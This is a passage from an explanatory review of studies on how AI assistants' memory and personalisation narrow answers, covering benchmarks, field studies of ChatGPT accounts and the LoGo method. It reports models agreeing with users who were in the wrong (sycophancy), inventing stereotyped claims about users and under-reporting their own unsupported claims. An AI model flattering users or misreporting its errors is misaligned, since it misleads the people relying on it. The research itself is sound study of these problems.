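*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement with the user, and repetition. Its 1,700 test items are based on long conversations between 20 speakers, each treated as an assistant's user. The overall scores of six models fell by 26.2% to 61.1% when the models were given memory.

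Repetition is the part of OP-Bench closest to output narrowing. Models answered related but different questions about one of a user's interests, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were:

repetition score = 1 − average similarity between pairs of answers

A higher score therefore means more variety. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.9 without memory and between 54.0 and 63.3 with it, a smaller fall than in its overall score. Simple retrieval of past conversations caused the smallest falls in overall score, but for two Qwen models it caused the largest falls in variety. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 64.1 to 39.1. The measure compares the meaning of whole answers, so opening each one with a reminder that the user likes hiking could lower the score even if the advice varied.

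Hu and colleagues also measured how much attention each part of the prompt received, which indicates how strongly that part feeds into the model's calculations. Adjusted for length, memories received more than twice as much attention as the question. Memory systems also retrieved items for questions that had nothing to do with the user's past conversations. Both results could help explain why irrelevant preferences affect answers, although attention is only indirect evidence of what determines an answer.

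### Made-up details in a user profile

A model can also personalise from things the user never mentioned. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) studied this in *The Personalization Mirage* with a benchmark called MirageBench. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. A model judge then sorted 143,616 claims about these people into four categories: repeated facts, reasonable inferences from a fact, claims that relied on a stereotype, and claims with no basis.

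On average, 41.6% of a model's claims relied on a stereotype or had no basis, with models ranging from 35% to 49%. The share was higher when the task required more guessing. It was 27.0% for the gift, which a model could choose from the person's stated interests, and 57.8% for the home. It was also higher for people who fitted common stereotypes (44.8%) than for people who went against them (37.0%).

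Invented details could narrow an assistant's later answers if it stores them, though MirageBench does not measure the variety of answers. In a small pilot with two fictional people, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 built up more than 120 inferred attributes per person over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in its memory of one person even after that person described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. The models had instructions to preserve earlier entries, which probably raised the totals.

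Filling gaps in what is known about a user with stereotypes resembles shrinkage towards a group average. With shrinkage, however, the estimate relies less on the group average as the user's history grows. Several of the models in the pilot lacked this correction because they almost never removed an inference.

### Prompts that try to widen the answers

A reminder might be enough if the only problem were that models overlook whether a preference applies, so Feng and colleagues tested adding a sentence saying that some preferences might be inappropriate and that the model could ignore them. They also tested a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and their own method, RP-Reasoner. The table shows how often full answers correctly ignored a single irrelevant preference.

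| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reminder | Step-by-step reasoning | RP-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 38% | 2% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% | 4% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 2% | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 8% | 0% | 72% |

The reminder made little difference. The reasoning prompt did even worse, probably because its final step asked for a personalised suggestion. A similar prompt usually helped when the models only had to choose a label, so this result doesn't show that reasoning generally makes the problem worse.

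RP-Reasoner applies Bayes' rule to what the user wants:

p(intent | question, memory) ∝ p(question | intent, memory) × p(intent | memory)

For each possible intent, the model generates the question that a user with that intent would have asked and compares it with the user's actual question. Someone who wanted strong rhythms would probably have mentioned them, so a plain request for sleep audio suggests that the preference does not apply. The method ranks the intents separately by this comparison and by how plausible they are for the user, then picks the one with the best combined rank.

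This worked much better than the simpler prompts but reduced useful personalisation. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that correctly combined a preference with general suggestions fell from 94% to 78%. When the prompt contained several preferences, the four models handled all of them correctly in only 19% to 26% of cases, compared with at most 8% under the ordinary prompt. On real failures from a commercial assistant, RP-Reasoner reduced the average severity of errors from 1.90 to 1.07 on a 0 to 5 scale.

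Wang and colleagues tried a different remedy in PRISK. Before answering, the model considered whether it needed the profile and memories. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's recall of useful options from 39.1% to 45.4%, still far below the 86.5% it reached without personal context. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most of the five models tested, gaining 14.2 points.

The same step almost eliminated unneeded personal references in some models. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91.0. A model can therefore stop mentioning a person's job or health while its choice of options still depends on them, which would make the narrowing harder for the user to notice. But the model may have had good reason to use the profile, since someone's health and finances are relevant to advice about extra income, even though they are irrelevant to the definition of a balance sheet.

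Tan and colleagues tested changes that users could make themselves. Telling the model to give novel answers had little effect. Asking the question in ten different wordings increased the variety of answers both with and without memory, but the gap between the two remained. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not close the gap either. More reasoning slightly reduced variety.

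Other methods filter or compress the memories before the model reads them. Hu and colleagues found that some of these improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0%, but often reduced the accuracy of answers that depended on remembering the user, by up to 8.5%. The methods that preserved this accuracy improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

Models' reports of their own mistakes are also unreliable. In MirageBench, Qwen3-8B classified only 13.0% of its claims as stereotyped or baseless, while the judge classified 48.7% that way, the highest share for any model. Such self-checks were more useful for identifying which of a model's answers had more unsupported claims than for comparing models.

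A temporary or incognito chat avoids the narrowing by leaving out personal context, but the user also loses the benefits of personalisation and has to know in advance which questions need a wider answer.

### Invented users and model judges

Most of the people in these tests are at least partly artificial. PRISK's profiles include all ten attributes, whereas an assistant usually knows only some of them and may have inferred others wrongly. A complete profile gives a model more reasons to exclude options, so recall may have fallen more in the test than it would for an ordinary user. MemBubble's preferences come from real people, but each of its histories combines many people's conversations. These tests are therefore stronger evidence that personal context can narrow answers than of how much it narrows them for a typical user.

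Models also did most of the scoring, and how far to trust them depends on the task. MemBubble's judge had the fairly simple task of grouping equivalent answers. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.76 and 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.84. In MirageBench, the judge decided whether claims went beyond the evidence, and a human annotator agreed with it on 95.0% of 400 claims.

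Judging what someone else would find useful is harder. In PRISK, six annotators checked the model's usefulness labels in 34 records and agreed with 84% of them on average, though individual agreement ranged from 71% to 97%. The users were invented, so they could not correct the annotators' judgements.

The labels also use a low threshold for usefulness, because the model was instructed to exclude only options that were clearly impractical, harmful or irrelevant. An answer that picks the five best of 16 acceptable options therefore has a recall of only 31%, even if those five are exactly what the user needs.

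### Whether users want the narrower answer

Personalisation is sometimes meant to narrow answers. A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas does not want half of them to contain meat. In PRISK, annotators rated the usefulness of answers from 1 to 5. The average fell only slightly, from 4.6 without context to 4.5 with a profile and 4.3 with both a profile and memories, which suggests that the answers remained helpful despite listing fewer options. But someone who reads a single answer may not notice what it leaves out, so the ratings are weak evidence that nothing valuable was missing.

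Narrowing is harder to justify in MemBubble because each question concerns a different situation from the original preference, but Tan and colleagues leave open whether the preference applied in a particular case. Their measure also compares ten answers to the same question, while a user who asks for a musician normally sees only one. Narrowing matters more when a person asks many related questions and keeps getting the same suggestion, or when many people want ideas from outside their usual interests.

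The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for which 87 people supplied questions and memories from their ChatGPT accounts, along with notes on recent events. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question with and without the memories, and the person who had supplied it chose between the two answers.

| Instruction for using memories | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
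|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People had no clear overall preference for answers that used their memories, and liked those answers less when the instructions pushed the model to use memories more. Preferences also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48.1% to 36.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's without them by 59.5% to 30.7%.

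These choices do not show how much narrowing contributed, because participants judged each answer as a whole and might have disliked its tone or an intrusive personal detail. The researchers also selected the questions for which memories changed the answer most, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. Preferences were also not very stable, as ten participants who repeated some comparisons three days later favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time.

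Model judges predicted people's preferences poorly, even with access to their memories. When people had a strong preference, one judge picked the preferred answer only 59.6% of the time, little better than always choosing the more popular type. The judges also favoured answers with memories much more often than the users did. A developer who tuned an assistant with such a judge could therefore make it use memories more than its users would like.

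## Studies of assistants in use

In controlled tests, researchers decide what information a model gets about each user, but in real use that information depends on what the person has happened to talk about and what the software has stored. Some researchers have therefore collected answers and memories from real accounts, or had people use a chatbot and then measured what they asked, read or believed.

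### The same questions on 800 real accounts

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to put 13 questions to their own chatbots and paste the answers into a survey. Nine questions asked for five recommendations each, such as films, restaurants or companies the person might like. Two came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement. Participants had to open a new chat for each question, so that any personal information would come from the account. The researchers put the same questions to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developer interface, which gives the model no information about the user.

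On all nine recommendation questions, answers varied more across real accounts than across repeated requests without an account. When asked for companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without an account and 35% of the time in real accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. On one MMLU question, the models gave all four possible answers across real accounts.

Tests without accounts understate this variation because every request starts from the same text, so the answers differ only through randomness in the model's choice of words. Real users also have different memories, custom instructions and locations. But the chat apps may add hidden instructions or use different settings from the developer interface, and the study could not separate the effects of these from personalisation.

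Wang, Ho and Koyejo also simulated users in three ways. Adding someone's past conversation to the prompt, chosen at random or for its similarity to the question, produced less variation than real accounts did. Adding a short written profile often produced more variation than real accounts, which fits the suspicion that tests with complete profiles, such as PRISK, overstate the effect on a typical user.

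As with Pariser's two searches for "BP", differences between users do not show that anyone's options have narrowed. Suppose Ana's assistant always suggests the same five thrillers and Ben's always suggests the same five comedies. Their combined answers contain ten films, but each person sees only five. Tan and colleagues could detect this kind of narrowing because they asked each question ten times with the same memory, but the 800 users asked each question only once. Detecting it in real accounts would require participants to repeat each question several times with memory on and several times with it off.

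The sample may also be unusual, since 1,606 people started the survey and only half finished it. Some of those who dropped out did not want to log in to a chatbot account, and others found the chatbot too slow. The pasted answers seem mostly reliable. Of 32 shared chats that the researchers could check, 27 contained a proper answer to the right question, four included earlier conversation and one had the wrong content.

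### Which personalisation people want

In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues collected answers from these accounts in April and May 2025 and compared them with a survey of 1,200 people. Each person saw 20 of 60 questions to a chatbot and marked the ones for which they would want a personalised answer. For "What should I make for dinner tonight?", 66% wanted one, compared with 21% for two questions about Python code. People wanted personalisation more often for travel (56.5% of questions) and employment (52.6%) than for legal (31.1%) and technology questions (29.7%).

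To compare these wishes with what chatbots did, the researchers used the formula

personalisation = 1 − average share of users who received each of the five most common recommendations

If every user gets the same five films, the score is 0. By this measure, the chatbots usually personalised more than people wanted, except on cuisines and dating apps. However, the comparison is loose, because the formula also counts random differences between answers as personalisation, and the share of people who want a personalised answer need not equal the share of unusual recommendations.

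The result for cuisines is easier to interpret. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 users, Ethiopian food to four and Vietnamese food to one. The output was narrow here because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Examples from a wider range of people might help, but examples from the average user probably would not.

Differences between demographic groups were also much smaller in real accounts than in tests where the prompt states the user's identity. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini the user's race, it recommended the film *Black Panther* to 100% of Black users and 6% of White users. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended it to one of 400 users, half of whom were Black. The clearest difference in real accounts was that both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women.

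Borrowing examples from people of the same race or gender could make a system's answers less generic but more stereotyped. The survey also found that Black respondents were more worried than White respondents about answers that were too generic (6.2 against 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10) and about answers that stereotyped them (6.4 against 3.6). Women were more worried than men about both.

Many users were unaware that their chatbot had a memory. Among ChatGPT users, 68% did not know about the list of saved memories, including 55% of those whose list had entries. After seeing their list, 91% said they would use memory, but by the end of the study only 26% chose to keep personalisation on. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues suggest that seeing personalised answers changed people's minds. The wording of the last question may also have contributed, because it offered instructions for switching personalisation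 off and had no option for undecided participants. The study had asked participants to switch personalisation on, so some may have been restoring their usual setting.

### What ChatGPT stored about its users

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues analysed ChatGPT records that 80 people had requested under European data protection law and donated to research. Sixty-five of them had saved memories in their records, 2,050 in total.

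Users had rarely asked for these memories. The researchers searched the messages that led to each one for words such as "remember" or "save" and found an explicit request in only 4% of cases. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked, as OpenAI's documentation allows it to do with useful details. The search would have missed requests that were worded differently, so the true share of requested memories may be slightly higher.

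A model then labelled the memories, marking 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing especially sensitive data, such as health information. About a third of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to store it unless the user asked. The model marked 52% of the memories as containing psychological content, and 73% of these recorded a desire, a category that included preferences and goals. Content of this kind narrowed answers in Tan and colleagues' tests.

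Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. By their own definition, however, this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages or earlier memories. A memory can therefore score well even if it distorts the user's meaning. A more informative test used a model to judge whether each memory followed from the user's history:

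| Support in the user's history | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| A logical inference | 14% |
| Weak support | 5% |
| No support | 4% |

The judge could not see files that users had uploaded, so some of the unsupported memories may have been correct. In one example of weak support, a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else.

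Accurate memories can still add up to a skewed history, for example if a system stores a user's one request for a thriller but none of their evenings spent watching documentaries. *Biased or Personalized?* (Dash and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT in software work, asked 20 people about the memories ChatGPT had stored about them. Participants generally found the memories accurate, but several noted that some were out of date or came from one-off conversations that meant little to them. The study did not compare memories with people's wider interests or test how the memories changed later answers, so it is evidence about what could cause a filter bubble but does not directly test any of the three claims.

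### Answers under different political views

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT would infer a user's politics and change its answers to match. They invented one user with typical Republican views and one with typical Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming either party. They gave ChatGPT these views either as custom instructions, which users write in the settings, or as memories, which the researchers created by talking to it. They asked eight questions, such as how to improve the world, and compared the answers with those for a neutral user.

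ChatGPT saved no memories when the researchers repeated the statements up to ten times, so they tried longer discussions. Once it had saved a view on abortion this way, it saved some of the other views, such as support for gun control, after a single sentence. But 20 messages against diversity programmes had no effect, and ChatGPT saved that view only after the researchers wrote "Remember that I oppose DEI programs."

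The answers often suited the invented user's politics. Advice on improving the world included church programmes and secure borders when the custom instructions were Republican, and renewable energy and education for girls when they were Democratic. But the choice of news stories showed no relation to politics, and the answers on climate change were largely similar.

The researchers also measured how many words two answers had in common:

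overlap = number of different words in both answers / number of different words in either

| Answers compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Republican with memory, Republican with custom instructions | 0.23 |
| Democratic with memory, Democratic with custom instructions | 0.30 |
| Republican and Democratic, both with memory | 0.24 |
| Republican and Democratic, both with custom instructions | 0.24 |
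| Neutral and Republican (memory, custom instructions) | 0.25, 0.26 |
| Neutral and Democratic (memory, custom instructions) | 0.31, 0.32 |

The two sets of Republican answers were no more alike than Republican and Democratic ones. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found no consistent difference between memory and custom instructions and suggest that the two work in similar ways. But they collected too little data to settle this. They asked six of the questions only once for each combination of user and method, so they could not tell how much the answers would have differed by chance. When they repeated the request for news on another day, most of the stories changed.

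This test measured slant in what a system offers, not the number of options. Five of the eight questions asked for exactly three items, so the number could not fall on those. Evidence about news is especially scarce. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news and news sources that chatbots present. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked only one question about news, which adds little evidence.

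### Agreement with the user

An assistant can also narrow what a person hears by agreeing too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over about two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation or a memory profile, which is a model-written summary of that conversation.

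The test of agreement used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened without context and the estimated changes in percentage points.

| Model | Without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
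|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it summarised. Tan and colleagues similarly found that memory systems narrowed answers more than the full history did. However, the prompt with the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student. Even unrelated conversations raised agreement by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the user.

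The exact sizes of the changes in the table are uncertain. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so the table gives estimates for students who were neither, of whom there were only eight. The separate terms were not statistically significant, but a study of 38 people could easily miss a real difference between groups.

The researchers also tested whether two of the models matched students' political views. They asked each model for one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, and students rated how close each answer was to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the conversation made no significant difference to the ratings on average, but it raised them when the model could infer the student's views. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the model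 guessed a student's politics very accurately than when it made no guess. Conversations that reveal nothing about politics may therefore have little effect on political answers.

In Zewe's MIT News article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warned that people who outsource their thinking to a model over a long period may end up in an echo chamber. Jain and colleagues measured the models' responses after two weeks of conversation. They did not test Jain's warning, and they left the effect on students' beliefs to future work.

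### AI search and the questions people ask

An early experiment measured effects on people, though the systems it tested had no personal memory. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care or student debt, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chatbot based on a 2023 version of GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems searched the same balanced set of 47 documents.

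The researchers sorted each person's queries by whether they favoured the person's existing view. They then calculated

confirmatory querying = share of queries that favoured the view − share that opposed it

This was 1.5% with ordinary search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links. Chatbot users wrote longer and more opinionated queries, perhaps because the exchange felt like a conversation.

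Counting queries may exaggerate the difference, because people using ordinary search can also be selective about what they click. They opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that did not. The chatbot wrote a single summary, so its users had less choice over what to read, although they spent longer on answers that agreed with them. The study had no measure that covered selection in both queries and reading.

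The chatbot did not change people's stated opinions any more than ordinary search did, and the two groups' essays were equally one-sided. However, chatbot users later favoured a new article on their own side over one from the other side by about 1.8 points on the agreement scale, compared with 0.8 for search users.

In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately slanted the chatbot towards or against each person's view.

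| Measure | Agreed with the user | Neutral | Disagreed with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| One-sidedness of the essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Shift towards the user's existing side (6-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

A chatbot that agreed with people made their queries far more one-sided, while one that disagreed barely changed them. The shift in opinion was small, and its difference from the neutral group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The neutral group came from the first experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people between it and the other two groups. The comparison between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots is more reliable, and their users' opinion shifts differed by only 0.19 points.

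The experiment therefore provides evidence about the variety of information people seek and about their views over a period of about 20 minutes. It does not show that a chatbot's memory of a user would produce the same slant. Jain and colleagues' later results suggest that some models move towards a user's politics, but much less than a chatbot instructed to take one side.

### Following users over time

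In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss a topic in personal relationships, such as setting boundaries, with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of the earlier sessions, or one with a profile based on a survey.

People's sense of closeness to the chatbot and their view of its usefulness changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. The researchers did not measure whether the advice became less varied or whether people's views on any issue changed, so the trial does not test any of the three filter-bubble claims. It does show why a study over time needs a group without memory, since without one the researchers could have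 mistaken the effects of repeated use for effects of personalisation.

Akbulut and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments relevant to whether personalisation changes people. In a trial that also followed people over time, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied whether a chatbot had access to past chats. They found that access had no effect on users' social and emotional health, though it led users to see the chatbot more as a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring political arguments to a person had a small effect on persuasion compared with changes such as using a larger model. However, persuasion differs from narrowing, since a chatbot can leave out opposing views without arguing for anything.

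Memory can also influence what people talk about. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, one group's chatbot remembered measurements from a wearable device. That group wrote about half a standard deviation more about their bodies than the comparison group. If an assistant also saved what users wrote, its memory could fill with subjects it had raised itself, much as a streaming service's home page can skew a viewing history. This is only a possibility, since the study was about managing stress, and its other questions included whether participants noticed the memory, felt understood and handled stress differently.

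No study described here has measured a lasting effect of an assistant's memory on the variety of what people see or on what they believe. The closest to a direct test of beliefs is a trial called *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias* (Thaler and Wang, 2026), registered in August 2026 with data collection due to end in September. The registration contains no results. Thaler and Wang planned for 1,000 people to discuss US trade policy and the economy with an AI interviewer, then predict whether Donald Trump's approval ratings on these subjects would rise. Some would have help from an assistant that had read their interview, some would have help from one that had not, and some would have no assistant.

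Thaler and Wang are concerned that people may count their own opinion twice. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that a rating will rise, and an assistant with no information about them gives an estimate of 50%. If the person weights both equally, they end up at 60%. An assistant given their interview might estimate 60% instead, which would put the person at 65%, even though the assistant had added no new evidence in favour of a rise. The trial can detect such a shift within a single session. To find out whether it lasts, researchers would have to ask the same people again weeks or months later, as they did in the experiments on social media feeds.

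## Tests of adding population and community memory

A skewed history might do less harm if the system also had data on how other people choose. The most direct test of this idea is LoGo (short for local-global), from *From Personal to Collective* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025). They designed it for users with very little history and users with a long but skewed one. They argue that both groups get poor predictions because the system learns about each user in isolation.

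### How LoGo combines memories

LoGo's local memory comes from the user's own history. For each new film, LoGo uses the search method BM25 to find the most similar film the user has tagged, then adds it to the prompt. One version also adds a written user profile.

The global memory holds patterns from all users' records. In the trained version it is a LoRA module or a similar add-on. Because tastes change, the researchers sort everyone's records by date into phases, five by default, and train the add-on on one phase at a time:

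Φₜ = the weights that minimise the prediction error on the records from phase t, starting from Φₜ₋₁

Each phase starts from the previous phase's weights, so patterns that persist stay in the memory, while those that disappear from the data fade from it gradually. On film tagging, F1 was 0.619 with one phase, 0.644 with five and 0.656 with ten.

The third part, the mediator, is meant to settle conflicts between the two memories. If a user likes obscure films and most people like popular ones, it should follow the user's taste if that taste is lasting, and otherwise follow the population's. In the trained version, each user has a separate mediator, which is another small module. The researchers train it to reproduce the user's past answers while the model and both memories stay fixed.

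This training gives the mediator no way to detect a skewed history. If a streaming service's home page has filled someone's history with sci-fi, a mediator that predicts sci-fi as often as it appears there will fit the history well, but may undo any correction from the global memory. Shrinkage has a similar weakness with long histories, but its weights are explicit, whereas the mediator has no stated weight for either memory.

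Community memory replaces the one global module with several. LoGo converts each user's past queries and answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then averages the lists. A standard method called k-means groups users whose averages are close together, and LoGo trains a separate module for each group using only its members' records.

### Results with trained modules

Wang and colleagues tested the trained version on five LaMP tasks with the model Llama 3.1 8B. They used the 100 users with the longest histories as test users and trained the base model on the rest. The main comparison is with OPPU, an earlier method that trains a separate module on each user's history. These are the film-tagging results with a single global memory:

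| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.542 | 0.503 |
| OPPU | 0.702 | 0.612 |
| OPPU + one retrieved film | 0.588 | 0.524 |
| OPPU + retrieved film and profile | 0.581 | 0.528 |
| LoGo | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| LoGo + one retrieved film | 0.724 | 0.642 |
| LoGo + retrieved film and profile | 0.724 | 0.644 |

The global memory's apparent benefit depends on whether the models use retrieval. Without retrieval, LoGo's accuracy is 0.008 higher than OPPU's. With one retrieved film, it is 0.136 higher, mainly because retrieval made OPPU much less accurate. This is odd, since adding a randomly chosen item to the base model's prompt raised its accuracy to 0.569. Wang and colleagues do not explain why a relevant film would lower OPPU's accuracy so much, so the smaller difference is probably the safer estimate of the benefit.

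The base model had also already learned from other users, so the experiment compares some use of other people's records with more. Part of LoGo's gain could come from the extra training. The researchers define the global memory as covering all users, which may include the test users.

Dividing users into communities improved the results further. The table shows the version with a retrieved item and a profile. The last column is ROUGE-1, which counts single words.

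| Communities | Film accuracy | Film F1 | News accuracy | News F1 | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.644 | 0.842 | 0.627 | 0.527 |
| 5 | 0.739 | 0.668 | 0.854 | 0.650 | 0.536 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.689 | 0.852 | 0.649 | 0.538 |
| 20 | 0.740 | 0.673 | 0.849 | 0.640 | 0.516 |

Five or ten communities did better than one on all three tasks. Scores dropped slightly with 20, perhaps because each community had too few records. On news headlines, however, no number of communities did better than a single global memory.

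These scores do not measure whether communities make the output more or less varied. LoGo groups people by their histories, so members of a community could share the same skew. A diversity score for each number of communities would help check this, but the paper reports none.

The trained version's star-rating results contain an error. For LoGo with 20 communities, the paper gives a root mean squared error of 0.237 and a mean absolute error of 0.248, but the former can never be smaller than the latter. The other rows are also inconsistent if predictions are whole numbers of stars. Every miss would then be at least one star, so a mean absolute error of 0.188 would imply a root mean squared error of at least 0.43, but the paper gives 0.205. At least one of the two columns must be wrong or mislabelled, so these results are not useful evidence for or against global memory.

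### Users with the most and the least history

Wang and colleagues tested the two problems separately. They treated the quarter of users with the most history as prone to skew and the quarter with the least as cold starts. The table gives film-tagging results with and without the global memory. Diversity is the normalised entropy of each user's predicted tags.

| Users | Version | F1 without | F1 with | Diversity without | Diversity with |
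|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least history | No retrieval | 0.526 | 0.579 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Least history | Retrieval | 0.493 | 0.582 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Most history | No retrieval | 0.509 | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.736 |
| Most history | Retrieval | 0.453 | 0.506 | 0.745 | 0.780 |

(The paper labels the low-history results as news categorisation in the table but as film tagging in the text. The scores are much closer to its other film-tagging scores.)

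Adding the global memory raised F1 in every comparison. For users with the least history, it also raised accuracy from 0.620 to 0.667 without retrieval and from 0.576 to 0.656 with it. Wang and colleagues conclude that global memory helps users with little history and reduces bias for very active users.

The second conclusion holds only if active users' histories are skewed, which the researchers did not measure. A person who has tagged 500 films may have watched a bit of everything, and short histories are more often lopsided by chance. The researchers could have measured how much the mix of tags in each user's history differed from the mix in their test films, then grouped users by that difference.

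Diversity scores for the low-history group would also have been useful. If global memory raised diversity just as much for those users, the increase would have little to do with long, skewed histories. The gains in F1 show no clear pattern, since active users gained more than low-history users without retrieval (0.095 against 0.053) but less with it (0.053 against 0.089).

The paper does not specify which users the quarters came from. If they came from the 100 test users, each quarter has 25 people, and the "cold-start" users have longer histories than most people in LaMP. The sizes of the gains are also puzzling. LoGo without its global memory and retrieval is close to OPPU, and the full LoGo's F1 across all the test users was only 0.018 higher than OPPU's, yet both of the outer quarters gained much more than that. These results can both be correct, because F1 scores for groups do not average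 exactly to the overall score, but they would mean that the middle half gained little or that the quarters came from a different set of users.

Wang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of each difference is due to chance. With only 25 people in a group, a few unusual users could change the result noticeably.

They also tested short histories by limiting each user to 20 or 40 past items, and global memory helped most under these limits. This is better evidence about cold starts than the comparison of quarters because it changes the amount of history for the same people. However, the remaining items may have matched the user's current tastes less well, so the gain may not be due to length alone.

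### What normalised entropy measures

Normalised entropy is calculated separately for each user:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

Here pᵢ is the share of the user's predictions that carry tag i, and n is the number of possible tags. For headlines, which have no fixed labels, the researchers sorted the generated texts into clusters and used each cluster's share instead.

A score of 0.703 is equivalent to spreading predictions evenly over 6.7 of the 15 tags, and a score of 0.736 is equivalent to spreading them over 7.3. The global memory therefore widened the active users' predictions by a little more than half a tag.

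A wider spread is not necessarily better. Suppose 80% of a user's films are sci-fi, 10% comedy and 10% drama. If these were the only tags available, perfect predictions would have a normalised entropy of 0.58. With LaMP's 15 tags, it would be 0.24. A value of 1 would mean that the system used all 15 tags equally often, which would be badly wrong for this user. The table compares five ways of tagging this user's films.

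| Predictions | Normalised entropy (15 tags) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every film correct | 0.24 | 100% |
| Always "sci-fi" | 0 | 80% |
| 80% "sci-fi", 10% "comedy", 10% "drama", assigned at random | 0.24 | 66% |
| 80% "drama", 10% "sci-fi", 10% "comedy", assigned at random | 0.24 | 17% |
| All 15 tags equally often, assigned at random | 1 | 7% |

Three of these have the same entropy, although their accuracy ranges from 17% to 100%. Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares, not on which tags they belong to or whether the predictions are correct.

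LoGo's results also show that a version with higher diversity can have lower accuracy. For active users, the version with retrieval and no global memory had a diversity of 0.745 and an F1 of 0.453. The version with global memory and no retrieval had a slightly lower diversity, 0.736, but a much higher F1, 0.604.

Diversity and F1 rose together, which counts in LoGo's favour because adding tags at random would have raised diversity and lowered F1. LaMP's F1 gives every tag equal weight, so a large increase suggests that the system improved on less common tags. But a system that got better at tagging films in general would produce the same pattern, since it could use more of the description and rely less on a few common tags. To tell whether 0.736 is an improvement on 0.703, we would need the entropy of the tags these users chose for the same films.

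### LoGo with prompts alone

Wang and colleagues also built a version for models whose weights they could not change, and tested it with Claude 3.7. In each phase, the model updates a written memory for each user, using that user's new films and tags. It then reads these personal memories and updates a global memory, a list of 20 points about the whole population.

The mediator is now an instruction in the prompt to balance the user's memory and the global memory, both of which are included, and to answer with one tag from the list without an explanation. The prompt does not include how many films either memory is based on, although shrinkage uses that number to weight each source. The model has to guess how much weight to give a user's profile that may summarise five films or five hundred.

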